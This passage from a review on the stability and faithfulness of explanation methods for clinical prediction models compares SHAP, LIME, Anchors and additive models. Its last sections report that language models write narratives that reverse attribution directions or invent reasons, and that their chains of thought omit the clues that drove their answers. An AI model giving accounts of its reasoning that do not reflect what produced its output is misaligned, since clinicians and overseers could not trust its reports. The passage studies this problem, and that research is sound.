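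*Explainability in action* tested stability without this step. It added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input, including coded answers, and summed the resulting changes in the attributions. The paper warns that this noise is not realistic patient variation. On early-stage diabetes data, which consist mostly of yes-or-no symptoms, the average total change for a random forest was 0.0002 with SHAP and 0.0672 with LIME. But a forest separates "no" (0) from "yes" (1) at about 0.5, so changing a 1 to 1.01 doesn't affect its prediction. SHAP's excellent score was therefore almost guaranteed, and most of LIME's change probably came from its own random sampling.

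SHAP's changes were larger on two datasets with continuous measurements, at 0.0132 for diabetic eye disease and 0.0078 for breast cancer. LIME's were about 0.042 on both. The same test covered Anchors, which finds an if-then rule under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction. Its breast cancer rules had about two conditions each. One minus the overlap between the rules found before and after the noise averaged 0.72 at the loosest setting. Two-condition rules that share one feature would score 0.67, so the noise usually replaced at least half of the rule.

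In *ProfileXAI*, which describes a system that chooses among explanation methods for each patient, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) measured local Lipschitz values on 100 cases from each of two medical datasets, using a neural network for heart disease and a random forest for thyroid cancer recurrence. The table gives averages and standard deviations. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

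| | Heart disease | Thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 1.65 ± 0.58 |
| Anchors | 0.88 ± 0.29 | 1.49 ± 0.66 |
| SHAP | 1.76 ± 1.25 | 1.97 ± 0.46 |

Corrales and colleagues conclude that LIME is the most robust method, but this is true only of the heart data. On the thyroid data, Anchors has the lowest average, and the differences between the three methods' averages are small compared with their spread. The two tasks used different models and different patients, so the results can't show whether the model or the patients made LIME so much less stable on the thyroid data.

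LIME was also the less stable method in *Explainability in action* and the more stable one in *ProfileXAI*. The two studies differ in their models, data and measures, so neither supports a general ranking of LIME and SHAP. (How far different methods disagree about the same patient is a separate question.)

### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations vary when the patient and model stay the same. They explained each prediction five times, drawing a new baseline of 100 records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows results for a transformer (a type of neural network) designed for tabular data, with randomly drawn baselines.

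| Data | Features | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top three differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Heart rhythm disorders | 278 | 36.0% | 54.8% | about 80% |
| German credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| US credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

The medical samples were small, with 79 test patients for diabetes and 84 for heart rhythm. Even so, a clinician who reran the heart rhythm model's explanation for the same patient would have had more than a one in three chance of seeing a different main reason. On the US credit data, the rankings of reasons for confident predictions sometimes varied more than those for uncertain ones.

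On the four datasets other than heart rhythm (the fourth is a US income survey), the attributions changed very little between runs. The distance between two runs almost never exceeded the threshold Hwang and colleagues set using random allocations of credit. The rankings still changed because many features were nearly tied, as in the two-lab example. A developer who checks only the distance would miss these changes and conclude that the explanations are stable.

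More baseline data reduced the disagreement. With all 313 training patients as the diabetes baseline, it fell to about zero. Because there were only eight features, the software could also try all 256 subsets, so the calculation involved no random sampling. On the US credit data, increasing the baseline from 100 to 1,600 people reduced the share of differing top-three lists from 49% to 19%.

Umbrico and colleagues ran a similar check on their breast radiotherapy model, with 3,670 patients and five runs per method. The average overlap of the top ten attributes was 0.671 for LIME (about eight attributes in common) and 0.433 for SHAP (about six). The test was fairly harsh on SHAP, which used a new baseline of 30 patients in each run and tried only 300 feature subsets. Their own rule-based score is always the same for the same patient, but a method with no randomness can still react strongly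 to a feature deviation, and they note that they did not test the score on altered patient data.

Sampling variation also makes feature deviations harder to study. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, therefore first measured how much each method varies on unchanged data. He then replaced people's ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands, each set drawn in two ways, and explained a fixed model's predictions for 120 people from US census data. The change in KernelSHAP's attribution to age was larger than its sampling variation in all six versions. LIME's was larger in only two, because its attributions varied so much from run to run. Without that baseline, some of LIME's random variation would have looked like an effect of the banding.

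With three bands, the ages changed by 6.4 years on average, a sizable deviation, and KernelSHAP's baseline ages changed along with the person's own. The top three features still usually stayed the same.

### After retraining

When a hospital updates its model, the explanation for the same patient may change. *Signal or noise?* tested this on neural networks that read electrocardiograms. The networks had the same training data but different random starting points, and all performed well. Their attribution maps for the same recording had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter, the average was 0.57.

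*A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* compared lists of the 100 most important genes from survival models for 15 cancers, each trained many times on different parts of the data. It measured their overlap with the Kuncheva index, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for chance overlap. Permutation importance, which scrambles one gene at a time, had a median index of about 0.02. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, exceeded 0.41 for a type of brain tumour. These results matter more to a researcher looking for genes to study than to a clinician with one patient. Hwang and colleagues found that, on small datasets including the diabetes data, retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the baseline.

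### When an explanation should change

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, like the fixed list of "age, blood pressure, lactate" described earlier, has the lowest possible sensitivity. Real methods can come close to this. In the radiotherapy study, four attributes, including unknown diabetes status, appeared in LIME's top five for nearly every patient. This near-fixed list partly explains LIME's good overlap between runs.

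Hwang and colleagues found another misleading kind of stability when the baseline is replaced with 100 typical records, a common shortcut that finds these records by grouping similar people together. The explanations barely varied between runs, but for a decision tree on the US credit data, 89% of them had a different top three from the explanation that used the full baseline, compared with 6% for randomly drawn baselines. Fixing the random seed has a similar weakness. The software always draws the same samples, so the clinician sees the same chart every time, but the choice of chart is still arbitrary.

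An explanation should also change when the prediction does, as Tonekaboni and colleagues' consistency metric requires. A stability test therefore has to record the predicted risk, not just the predicted class, before and after each deviation, because a risk can rise from 52% to 95% without crossing a 50% cut-off.

A patient's predicted risk can stay the same while the reasons for it change. If creatinine rises while lactate falls, the two effects may cancel, and a faithful chart should show both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone trying to understand the disease needs the influences that stay consistent across similar patients. A clinician deciding about one patient arguably needs some of each, which makes it hard to set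 a single target for stability.

### Averaging

Averaging over repeated runs is the safest remedy for variation caused by random sampling. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that ran LIME 20 times for each case. The average of 20 independent runs has less than a quarter of the random variation of one run and still describes the same patient, but averaging does not correct measurement error.

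To make explanations more stable under feature deviations, developers can average the explanations for many slightly altered versions of the patient's data. In the two-lab example, suppose the software adds random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both scores and averages the gradients. The attribution before the repeat test is then about (0.56, 0.44) instead of (1, 0), and the attribution after it is about (0.44, 0.56). The change in attribution per unit change in input falls from 10 to about 1.1.

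If one score moves by 0.05, the original gradient predicts the new output exactly and the averaged one doesn't, but if the score moves up or down by 0.5, the averaged gradient has about half the squared error of the original. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that averaging can improve fidelity to larger changes if, roughly, the explanation varies much more across the neighbourhood than the model does. On images of handwritten digits, averaging cut the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity (the squared error in predicting the effect of such changes) from 4.12 to 1.84. On small colour photographs, the infidelity fell a little but the sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

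*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can also make it much less faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a choice between fidelity at a single point and fidelity across its neighbourhood. For a clinician, the sensible neighbourhood is the range of values a repeat test might give. Averaging over a wider range mixes in patients who are really different.

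An explanation method can also only partly make up for a model whose predictions change abruptly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved an upper limit on how fast averaged gradients and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The limit is higher for a steeper model and lower when the average covers a wider range of inputs. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved robustness guarantees for SHAP and other methods, and these guarantees also depend on how smooth the model is. If a model's predicted risk jumps whenever potassium passes 5.0, smoothing the model may be better than smoothing its explanation.

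### Intervals and near-ties

A display can show the variation instead of hiding it. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends confidence intervals for each patient's SHAP values. In the CLIX-M checklist, Brankovic and colleagues recommend resampling the data and retraining the model to find out how certain an explanation is. These are good checks, but an interval reflects only the factors the developer varied. A clinician can't use an interval from retraining to judge whether a second potassium test would change the chart.

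Hwang and colleagues give an example of a fuller report, for a loan applicant whom a model rated a bad risk with 94% probability. Over five runs, the attribution for savings ranged from 0.028 to 0.065 and its rank from first to fourth. They call a feature part of the "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. This applicant had no stable-core features, while the typical applicant in that dataset had three. A warning that the order of the reasons is unreliable would have been more accurate than any single chart.

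The computing time is moderate. One of Hwang and colleagues' US credit runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 people on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per explanation, so five explanations would take under a minute. That is acceptable for planning radiotherapy but slow for a cardiac arrest alarm. Intervals also give the clinician more to read, and Hwang and colleagues did not test whether anyone understands the report better than a plain chart.

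Showing near-ties is simpler. In the two-lab example, suppose the true scores are 5.1 and 5.0 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A would have the larger Shapley value in about 64% of tests and B in the rest. A display could show A and B side by side as "about equally important". That description would be fair after either test and takes no longer to read than a ranking.

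Developers would have to set a threshold for how close two features must be to count as tied, and a small deviation can also move them across that threshold. The display would then change from "about equal" to "A slightly ahead", which is much less likely to mislead a clinician than a change in the top feature from A to B.

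## Post hoc explanations compared with models that can be read directly

Explanations from widely used post hoc methods can meet all four requirements without being faithful to the model, as can a fixed list like "age, blood pressure, lactate".

### Where a local approximation fails

LIME's linear model can only show risk rising or falling at a constant rate as a feature increases. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death at a body temperature of 37°C, 9% at 36 or 38°C, and 21% at 35 or 39°C. For a patient at 37°C, LIME's altered copies of the patient are spread equally above and below that temperature, so the best-fitting line is flat. Temperature therefore gets a contribution of zero and is left out of the chart, even though a fever of 39°C would more than quadruple the predicted risk.

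A developer can catch this by checking how well the line reproduces the black box's outputs on the copies. Here the line accounts for none of the variation in those outputs, which a chart of the contributions alone doesn't show.

LIME's contributions also don't have to add up to any particular value. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* explains one patient's low predicted risk of heart disease with the absence of angina during exercise (−0.13), a type of chest pain (−0.02) and a flat segment on the electrocardiogram (+0.19). These sum to +0.04, which is odd for a low risk. LIME may have worked as designed, but the reader can't use the sum to check whether something important is missing. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) add in *To explain or not to explain?* that an approximation may not use the same features as the black box.

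### Correlated features and impossible patients

One weakness of SHAP is that its common versions fill in absent features with past patients' values, which creates some combinations that no real patient could have.

Suppose a model uses systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The patient's reading is 180/100 and the comparison patient's is 90/60. SHAP also needs the model's output for the mixtures 180/60 and 90/100. The first is unusual but possible, while the second is impossible because systolic pressure is the highest in each heartbeat and diastolic the lowest. The training data contain no readings like 90/100, so the model's output there could be almost anything.

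| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at 90/60 (comparison patient) | 10% | 10% |
| Risk at 180/60 | 20% | 20% |
| Risk at 90/100 (impossible) | 10% | 70% |
| Risk at 180/100 (this patient) | 30% | 30% |
| Shapley value, systolic | +15 | −15 |
| Shapley value, diastolic | +5 | +35 |

The two models give the same prediction for every reading a real patient could have, so no test on patient records would distinguish them. Yet the high systolic pressure raises the risk in one chart and lowers it in the other.

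A "conditional" version of SHAP avoids impossible patients by averaging only over past patients who match on the features revealed so far, but it can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose creatinine and urea, another blood test of kidney function, are both high in half of patients and both normal in the other half. The model reads only creatinine and predicts 30% if it is high and 10% if it is normal, so the average is 20%. For a patient with high values, revealing urea first shows that creatinine is also high and raises the expected output by 10 points. Revealing urea second adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, so urea gets 5 points, half of the total. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier papers that found this kind of error.

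So the developer has to choose between a chart that partly reflects how the model behaves on patients who could not exist and one that partly reflects correlations in the data, a choice few clinicians would know about.

### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most cared about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. They didn't compare the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things.

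The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Stricter versions of feature agreement count a shared feature only if both methods also give it the same sign (sign agreement) or the same rank (rank agreement). If one method lists lactate (+), age (+), urea (−) and another lists lactate (+), urea (−), age (−), feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

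Krishna and colleagues compared six post hoc explanation methods on criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation within a method doesn't account for the disagreements.

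Researchers asked 25 practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

In clinical studies, agreement between post hoc explanation methods ranges from almost none to close. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, the two methods shared all of their top three. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports rank correlations of at most 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. But permutation importance measures how much accuracy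 falls across all test patients when one feature's values are shuffled, so there is little reason to expect it to match an explanation of one patient's prediction.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this objection in general terms. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, treat absent features the same way and use the same baseline, then measuring each method's approximation error. It recommends reporting a real disagreement only if a difference remains. The objection is fair, and the earlier two-feature example supports it, since 16 and 24 points were both correct for feature A. But it doesn't help a clinician who sees one chart and doesn't know which question the chart answers.

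*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five explanation methods on medical text. The methods agreed less when the model was less confident, which is worrying because that is when a reader has most reason to look at an explanation.

### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Better software can't remove all of these problems. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

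If a model uses only lactate and predicts a 20% risk for a patient, against a baseline average of 15%, completeness fixes lactate's attribution at +5 percentage points. The attribution is the same whether the predicted risk is rising, flat or falling at the patient's lactate level, so a reader can't tell from it how a slightly higher lactate would change the prediction.

The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user wants to tell which of two behaviours a model has near a patient, such as a risk that rises with lactate or one that doesn't. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

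$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity here are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each behaviour, measured over the worst-case models. A coin flip reaches the same limit, with 0.5 for each.

The result assumes that the feature varies continuously, that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the patient with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks generally meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal the slope. Tree ensembles produce steps rather than slopes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but the lactate argument still applies.

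A worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP fails on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them hospital records. They tested how well attributions revealed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

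Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose we want to detect whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the inputs. By their formula, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting this for one feature, but testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. A single run can show a clinician exactly what risk the model would predict with a lactate of 2, but not what would happen if treatment lowered the lactate.

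### How the other requirements can cost fidelity

Developers can also make an explanation less faithful to the model by improving it. Suppose a faithful chart has five bars that sum to +1: latest creatinine +6, lowest creatinine −4, asthma −5, age +3 and transfer from another hospital +1.

| Change to the chart | Aim | Sum of the bars |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +1 |
| Keep the three largest bars | Simplicity | −3 |
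| Merge both creatinine bars into "kidney function, +2" | Natural representation | +1 |
| Average over similar patients, half of whom fall below the cut-off at which latest creatinine adds 6 points | Stability | −2 |
| Leave out asthma because its sign looks wrong | Plausibility | +6 |

Merging bars preserves their sum but hides the cancellation between them, as with the heart-rate bar earlier. If the developer merges the creatinine bars, leaves out asthma and shows the two largest remaining bars, the clinician sees "age +3, kidney function +2". This chart does very well on every standard except fidelity. The missing asthma bar would have been the largest after merging and the most likely to make a doctor question the model.

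Because of the disagreement problem, developers can also make explanations plausible by trying several methods and keeping the most sensible chart. If each of five methods independently had a 50% chance of producing a sensible chart, at least one would do so for 97% of predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

### Rudin's case for directly interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who co-developed the RiskSLIM scores, made the best-known case against explaining black boxes in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which ones. Rudin also argued that black boxes are often no more accurate than readable models on tabular data with meaningful features, so hospitals may be accepting this risk without gaining accuracy. On this view,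 nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well.

The argument about matching is a little too strong, because an explanation can answer a narrow question correctly without reproducing the whole model. For example, running the model again with a different lactate value shows how that change affects the output. The claim about accuracy therefore matters more, and researchers can test it.

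*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) agrees with Rudin but accepts that simple scores may be too inaccurate for complex data. It suggests other designs, including models that compare a patient with representative past patients and models that learn a weight for each group of related genes. Some of these are only partly readable. For example, a large weight shows that a group of genes matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

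### Generalized additive models

The generalized additive model, which Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records, is the strongest readable candidate for tabular data. It calculates the log-odds of the outcome by adding a constant, the value from one curve per feature and, in many versions, terms for selected pairs of features. A curve can show high risk at both low and high temperatures, which logistic regression can't do if it multiplies temperature by one fixed number.

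Suppose the constant is −2.0 and the curves give +0.9 for the patient's age, +0.7 for an oxygen saturation of 91% and −0.2 for the heart rate. The total is −0.6, which is a risk of 35%. If the oxygen curve gives −0.3 at a saturation of 96%, that reading would have lowered the total to −1.6 and the risk to 17%. These contributions are the actual terms the model adds to calculate the risk. A single bar showing +0.7 would be as ambiguous as the lactate attribution, but the developer can show the whole curve.

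Some generalized additive models use smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, a version popular in medicine, builds its curves from many small decision trees, adjusting the curve for one feature at a time in rotation. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* favours it because trees can keep features in their original units and capture sudden jumps in risk that smooth curves would miss.

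### Accuracy compared with black boxes

In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with a black-box boosted-tree model, using 387,407 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They trained the models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. Two other recent studies compared logistic regression with XGBoost, another black-box boosted-tree model: *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* and *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*.

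| Prediction | Readable model | AUC | Black-box AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, two hours after arrival | Additive model | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Admission, two hours after arrival | Logistic regression | 0.742 | 0.821 |
| Long hospital stay, patients from outside the training data | Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Critical outcome after emergency triage | Logistic regression | 0.813 | 0.828 |

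The additive model's loss of 0.004 was statistically significant because the test set was so large, but it amounts to only about four more wrongly ranked pairs of patients in every 1,000. Logistic regression lost far more on the same visits, so the additive model's curves and pairwise terms were worth including. In the triage study, the difference was not significant, but plausible values ranged from 0.010 in favour of logistic regression to 0.040 in favour of XGBoost, which is too wide a range to show that the two models perform equally well.

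*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a broader review of 143 papers covering 430 datasets, also found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features. Only 25 of the datasets were from health or biomedicine. The networks were also very small, with a median of 21 parameters where the papers gave enough detail to count, so the review provides little evidence about large modern networks.

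In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a newer additive model on 300 tabular datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. On 40 datasets, they also held out whole regions of the data to imitate patients unlike those seen in training. The additive model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method (p = 0.006). This result is encouraging for hospitals whose patients change over time, though the researchers created the shifts artificially. However, the model includes every pair of features, so a model with 40 features has 780 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

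### Objections to readable models

A readable formula can have obscure inputs. The emergency model, for example, uses an age-adjusted shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure and multiplied by age. The output can also be unclear, so a doctor could follow every step of a model and still misunderstand what it predicts. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among models that predict it. Most of these models ignored urine output, although it is the strongest indicator of prognosis in the standard definition.

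Even a familiar feature, such as the number of medicines a patient takes at home, can mislead. The emergency model's predicted risk rises once that number reaches about five. However, the main analysis counted medicines that staff had listed at any time before the patient left the department, and staff may make fuller lists for patients they are about to admit. If so, the rise partly reflects the decision to admit. To address this timing problem, Şakiroğlu and Çolak ran a separate analysis that counted only medicines listed by the time of each prediction.

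The curves can also be too complicated to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pairwise surfaces in popular additive models are so irregular that nobody can check them against medical knowledge. Koike's alternative limits each surface to one smooth hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms. Amann and colleagues report a more general concern that models are transparent only if they are small and their inputs are simple.

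Correlated features cause trouble here as well. Suppose creatinine and urea, on a common scale $z$, are always equal in the training data. These three models then make identical predictions:

| Creatinine curve | Urea curve | Total if both are 1 | Total if creatinine is 1 and urea is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2z$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z$ | $z$ | 2 | 4 |
| $5z$ | $-3z$ | 2 | −4 |

In the last model, urea looks protective. Each set of curves represents its own model exactly, but the data can't show which model is right. The choice matters when a patient's urea rises without the creatinine, as it can in dehydration. A black box has the same ambiguity but doesn't display it, whereas a doctor reading these curves can at least see the negative one for urea and object.

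Images and free text are the hardest inputs for models that can be read directly. An additive model of pixels would need a tumour to appear in the same place in every scan, and one built on single words can't properly handle negations such as "no fever". Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that models that are transparent by design often lack the capacity for imaging data. Concept bottleneck models are a compromise, but the stage that turns the image into concepts is still a black box.

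### Accuracy as a reason to act

Some researchers think this debate puts too much weight on explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual predictions to clinicians, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Pierce and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that a doctor needs an "epistemic warrant", a good enough reason to believe that an action will help, and that proven accuracy is usually enough in daily practice. Sailors, for example, ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy long before anyone knew why it worked.

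A convincing explanation can also be harmful. Doctors used to give dopamine to protect the kidneys because it increases urine output. Trials later linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

However, accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit. Amann and colleagues examined a black-box model that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts dispatchers to cardiac arrests. It recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and it recognised them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the tool recognised no more arrests than those without it, because they rarely acted properly on its alerts. The lack of explanations may have contributed, but so may the many false alarms. Arrests make up less than 1% of calls. If 100 of 10,000 calls were arrests, a tool that caught 85 of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the other calls would produce 283 alerts, 70% of them false. The trial didn't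 test whether explanations would have changed the dispatchers' behaviour.

Pierce and colleagues themselves give the best answer to the argument from accuracy. Accuracy justifies using a system for a group, but it can't reveal a mistake about an unusual patient. If a system is right for 95% of 980 typical patients and 40% of 20 unusual ones, its overall accuracy is still 94%. The justification may also fail at another hospital, for instance if the system learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine rather than the disease. More testing at the same hospitals would not have exposed the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia records.

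This answer is a better argument for readable models than for post hoc charts. Developers and doctors can inspect an additive model's curves before anyone uses it. A SHAP chart for one unusual patient has all the weaknesses described above, so it is a poor way to discover that the system is wrong about that patient. For tabular data, being able to inspect the model seems worth a loss of 0.004 in AUC. For scans and notes, where no readable model may be accurate enough, hospitals have to rely mainly on validating the system with their own patients and continuing to monitor it.

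## Explanations written by language models

Language models can process free text, which additive models handle badly, and they write explanations in ordinary sentences. A hospital can use one to turn another model's feature attributions into prose, so that "lactate +6" becomes "the high lactate raised this patient's risk". It can also use a language model to generate both a diagnosis and the reasons for it.

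When a language model turns feature attributions into prose, software can check every feature, sign and value in the text against the table of attributions. A perfect match shows only that the text is faithful to the attributions, which may misdescribe the risk model. When a language model explains its own diagnosis, there is no such table. Readers can check its facts against the patient's record and its medical claims against the literature, but to find out whether the stated reasons led to the diagnosis, researchers have to change the case and run the model again.

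### NEURON, from risk model to paragraph

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. The system starts with a model that predicts death in hospital from 18 features, such as age, urine output and lowest oxygen saturation. The researchers added features from SNOMED CT, a standard hierarchy of clinical terms. Some are counts of the patient's conditions in each category, and another 32 encode where the conditions sit in the hierarchy. With the best of four model types, the added features raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77.

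SHAP calculates each feature's contribution. The software ranks the features by size of contribution, notes whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and merges the 32 numbers into one item because nobody could interpret them separately. Next it retrieves SNOMED entries for the patient's conditions, notes from the same stay, and a hand-made list with a threshold and usual direction for each of the 18 features. Ordinary code writes the sections that list the features, their values and their effects. A language model adds a closing paragraph that combines everything.

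The researchers generated the narrative 30 times, apparently for a single patient's stay.

| Measure | Average | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.942 | Share of the main attributions, by size, whose features appear in the text |
| Completeness | 0.718 | Share of required features with name, value and direction all correct |
| Clinical plausibility | 0.683 | Agreement with the hand-made list |
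| Stability | 1.000 | Whether the same features appear in every run |

About 28% of the required features failed on name, value or direction. Direction errors have no separate rate, but they can't exceed that figure. Some of the failures may come from the scoring rather than the language model. The model wrote every narrative from the same SHAP values, but the researchers scored it against a newly resampled set, so a sign that flipped between samples would count as an error.

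The plausibility score gives 1 for agreement with the list, 0.5 for a neutral mention and 0 for a contradiction, so a text that only named the features would get 0.5. The score can also penalize faithful explanations. If a model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, a sentence that accurately reported this would get 0.

The perfect stability score was almost guaranteed, because the SHAP values, patient data and retrieved text stayed fixed and the prompt required the main features to appear. The underlying SHAP attributions were less stable, with an average overlap of 0.748 between lists of top features after small changes to the inputs.

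A second language model rated the narratives at 0.807 overall and a plain-text version of the SHAP values at 0.558. Their faithfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. Clinicians have not yet rated either.

The published sample paragraph attributes the patient's low oxygen to "likely" fluid in the lungs. That may be medically correct, but SHAP values contain no information about causes. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP, so a reader can't tell which parts describe the risk model and which parts the language model added. With a smaller language model, some narratives wrongly listed dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, among the patient's treatments.

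### Surprising attributions

Direction errors are most likely where the attributions look wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit scoring in which a borrower's income, age and plan to fund a venture all lowered the predicted risk, but the narrative described them as raising it. The overall risk level was right and the text read well, so a casual reader would not have noticed the error.

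*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in data on lending and hiring. Every language model copied at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but the models made more errors in stating whether a value had raised or lowered the prediction. On one lending dataset, the main cause was a few values that sound bad but had lowered the risk, such as having no checking account. The models described these values as raising the risk, as one would expect, despite the attributions. When nothing in the prompt supported an unfavourable decision, some models invented a reason. The strongest models mostly avoided these mistakes.

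Asthma in the pneumonia records is this kind of value. A weak language model might well write that asthma raised the risk, which would remove the one clue that could make a doctor question the prediction.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a remedy in which a language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished text. The system compares them with the SHAP table and sends the text back for rewriting if they don't match. This should catch a reversed asthma effect, but it can't catch the claim about fluid in the lungs, because the table has no entry to compare it with. It would be safer to let ordinary code write every sentence about the attributions and to label the rest as medical background.

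The attributions have to be in the prompt. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), narratives about the risk of death usually had the right direction but matched SHAP only modestly. Just 14 cases allowed the comparison with SHAP.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes one token at a time, and it learns from human text what a good medical explanation looks like. If it gives the diagnosis first, the explanation only has to fit that diagnosis. If it writes out its reasoning first (a chain of thought), the written steps can influence the answer because they become part of the model's input. But the input also includes the whole question, so a clue there can affect the answer without appearing in the steps.

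Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured this by removing one clue at a time from medical exam questions and asking each question 50 times. The effect of a clue $C$ is

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x_{-C})\,\log\frac{P(y\mid x_{-C})}{P(y\mid x)}$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question and $x_{-C}$ is the question without the clue. If a model splits evenly between two answers and then, without the clue, picks one of them seven times out of eight, the effect is about 0.32.

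One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat and refuses food. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Clue | Effect of removing it | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The explanations never mentioned the clue that mattered most. Across 30 questions, the correlation between a clue's effect and how often the explanations cited it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are rough (the range for Claude is 0.01 to 0.59), and all three models are now old.

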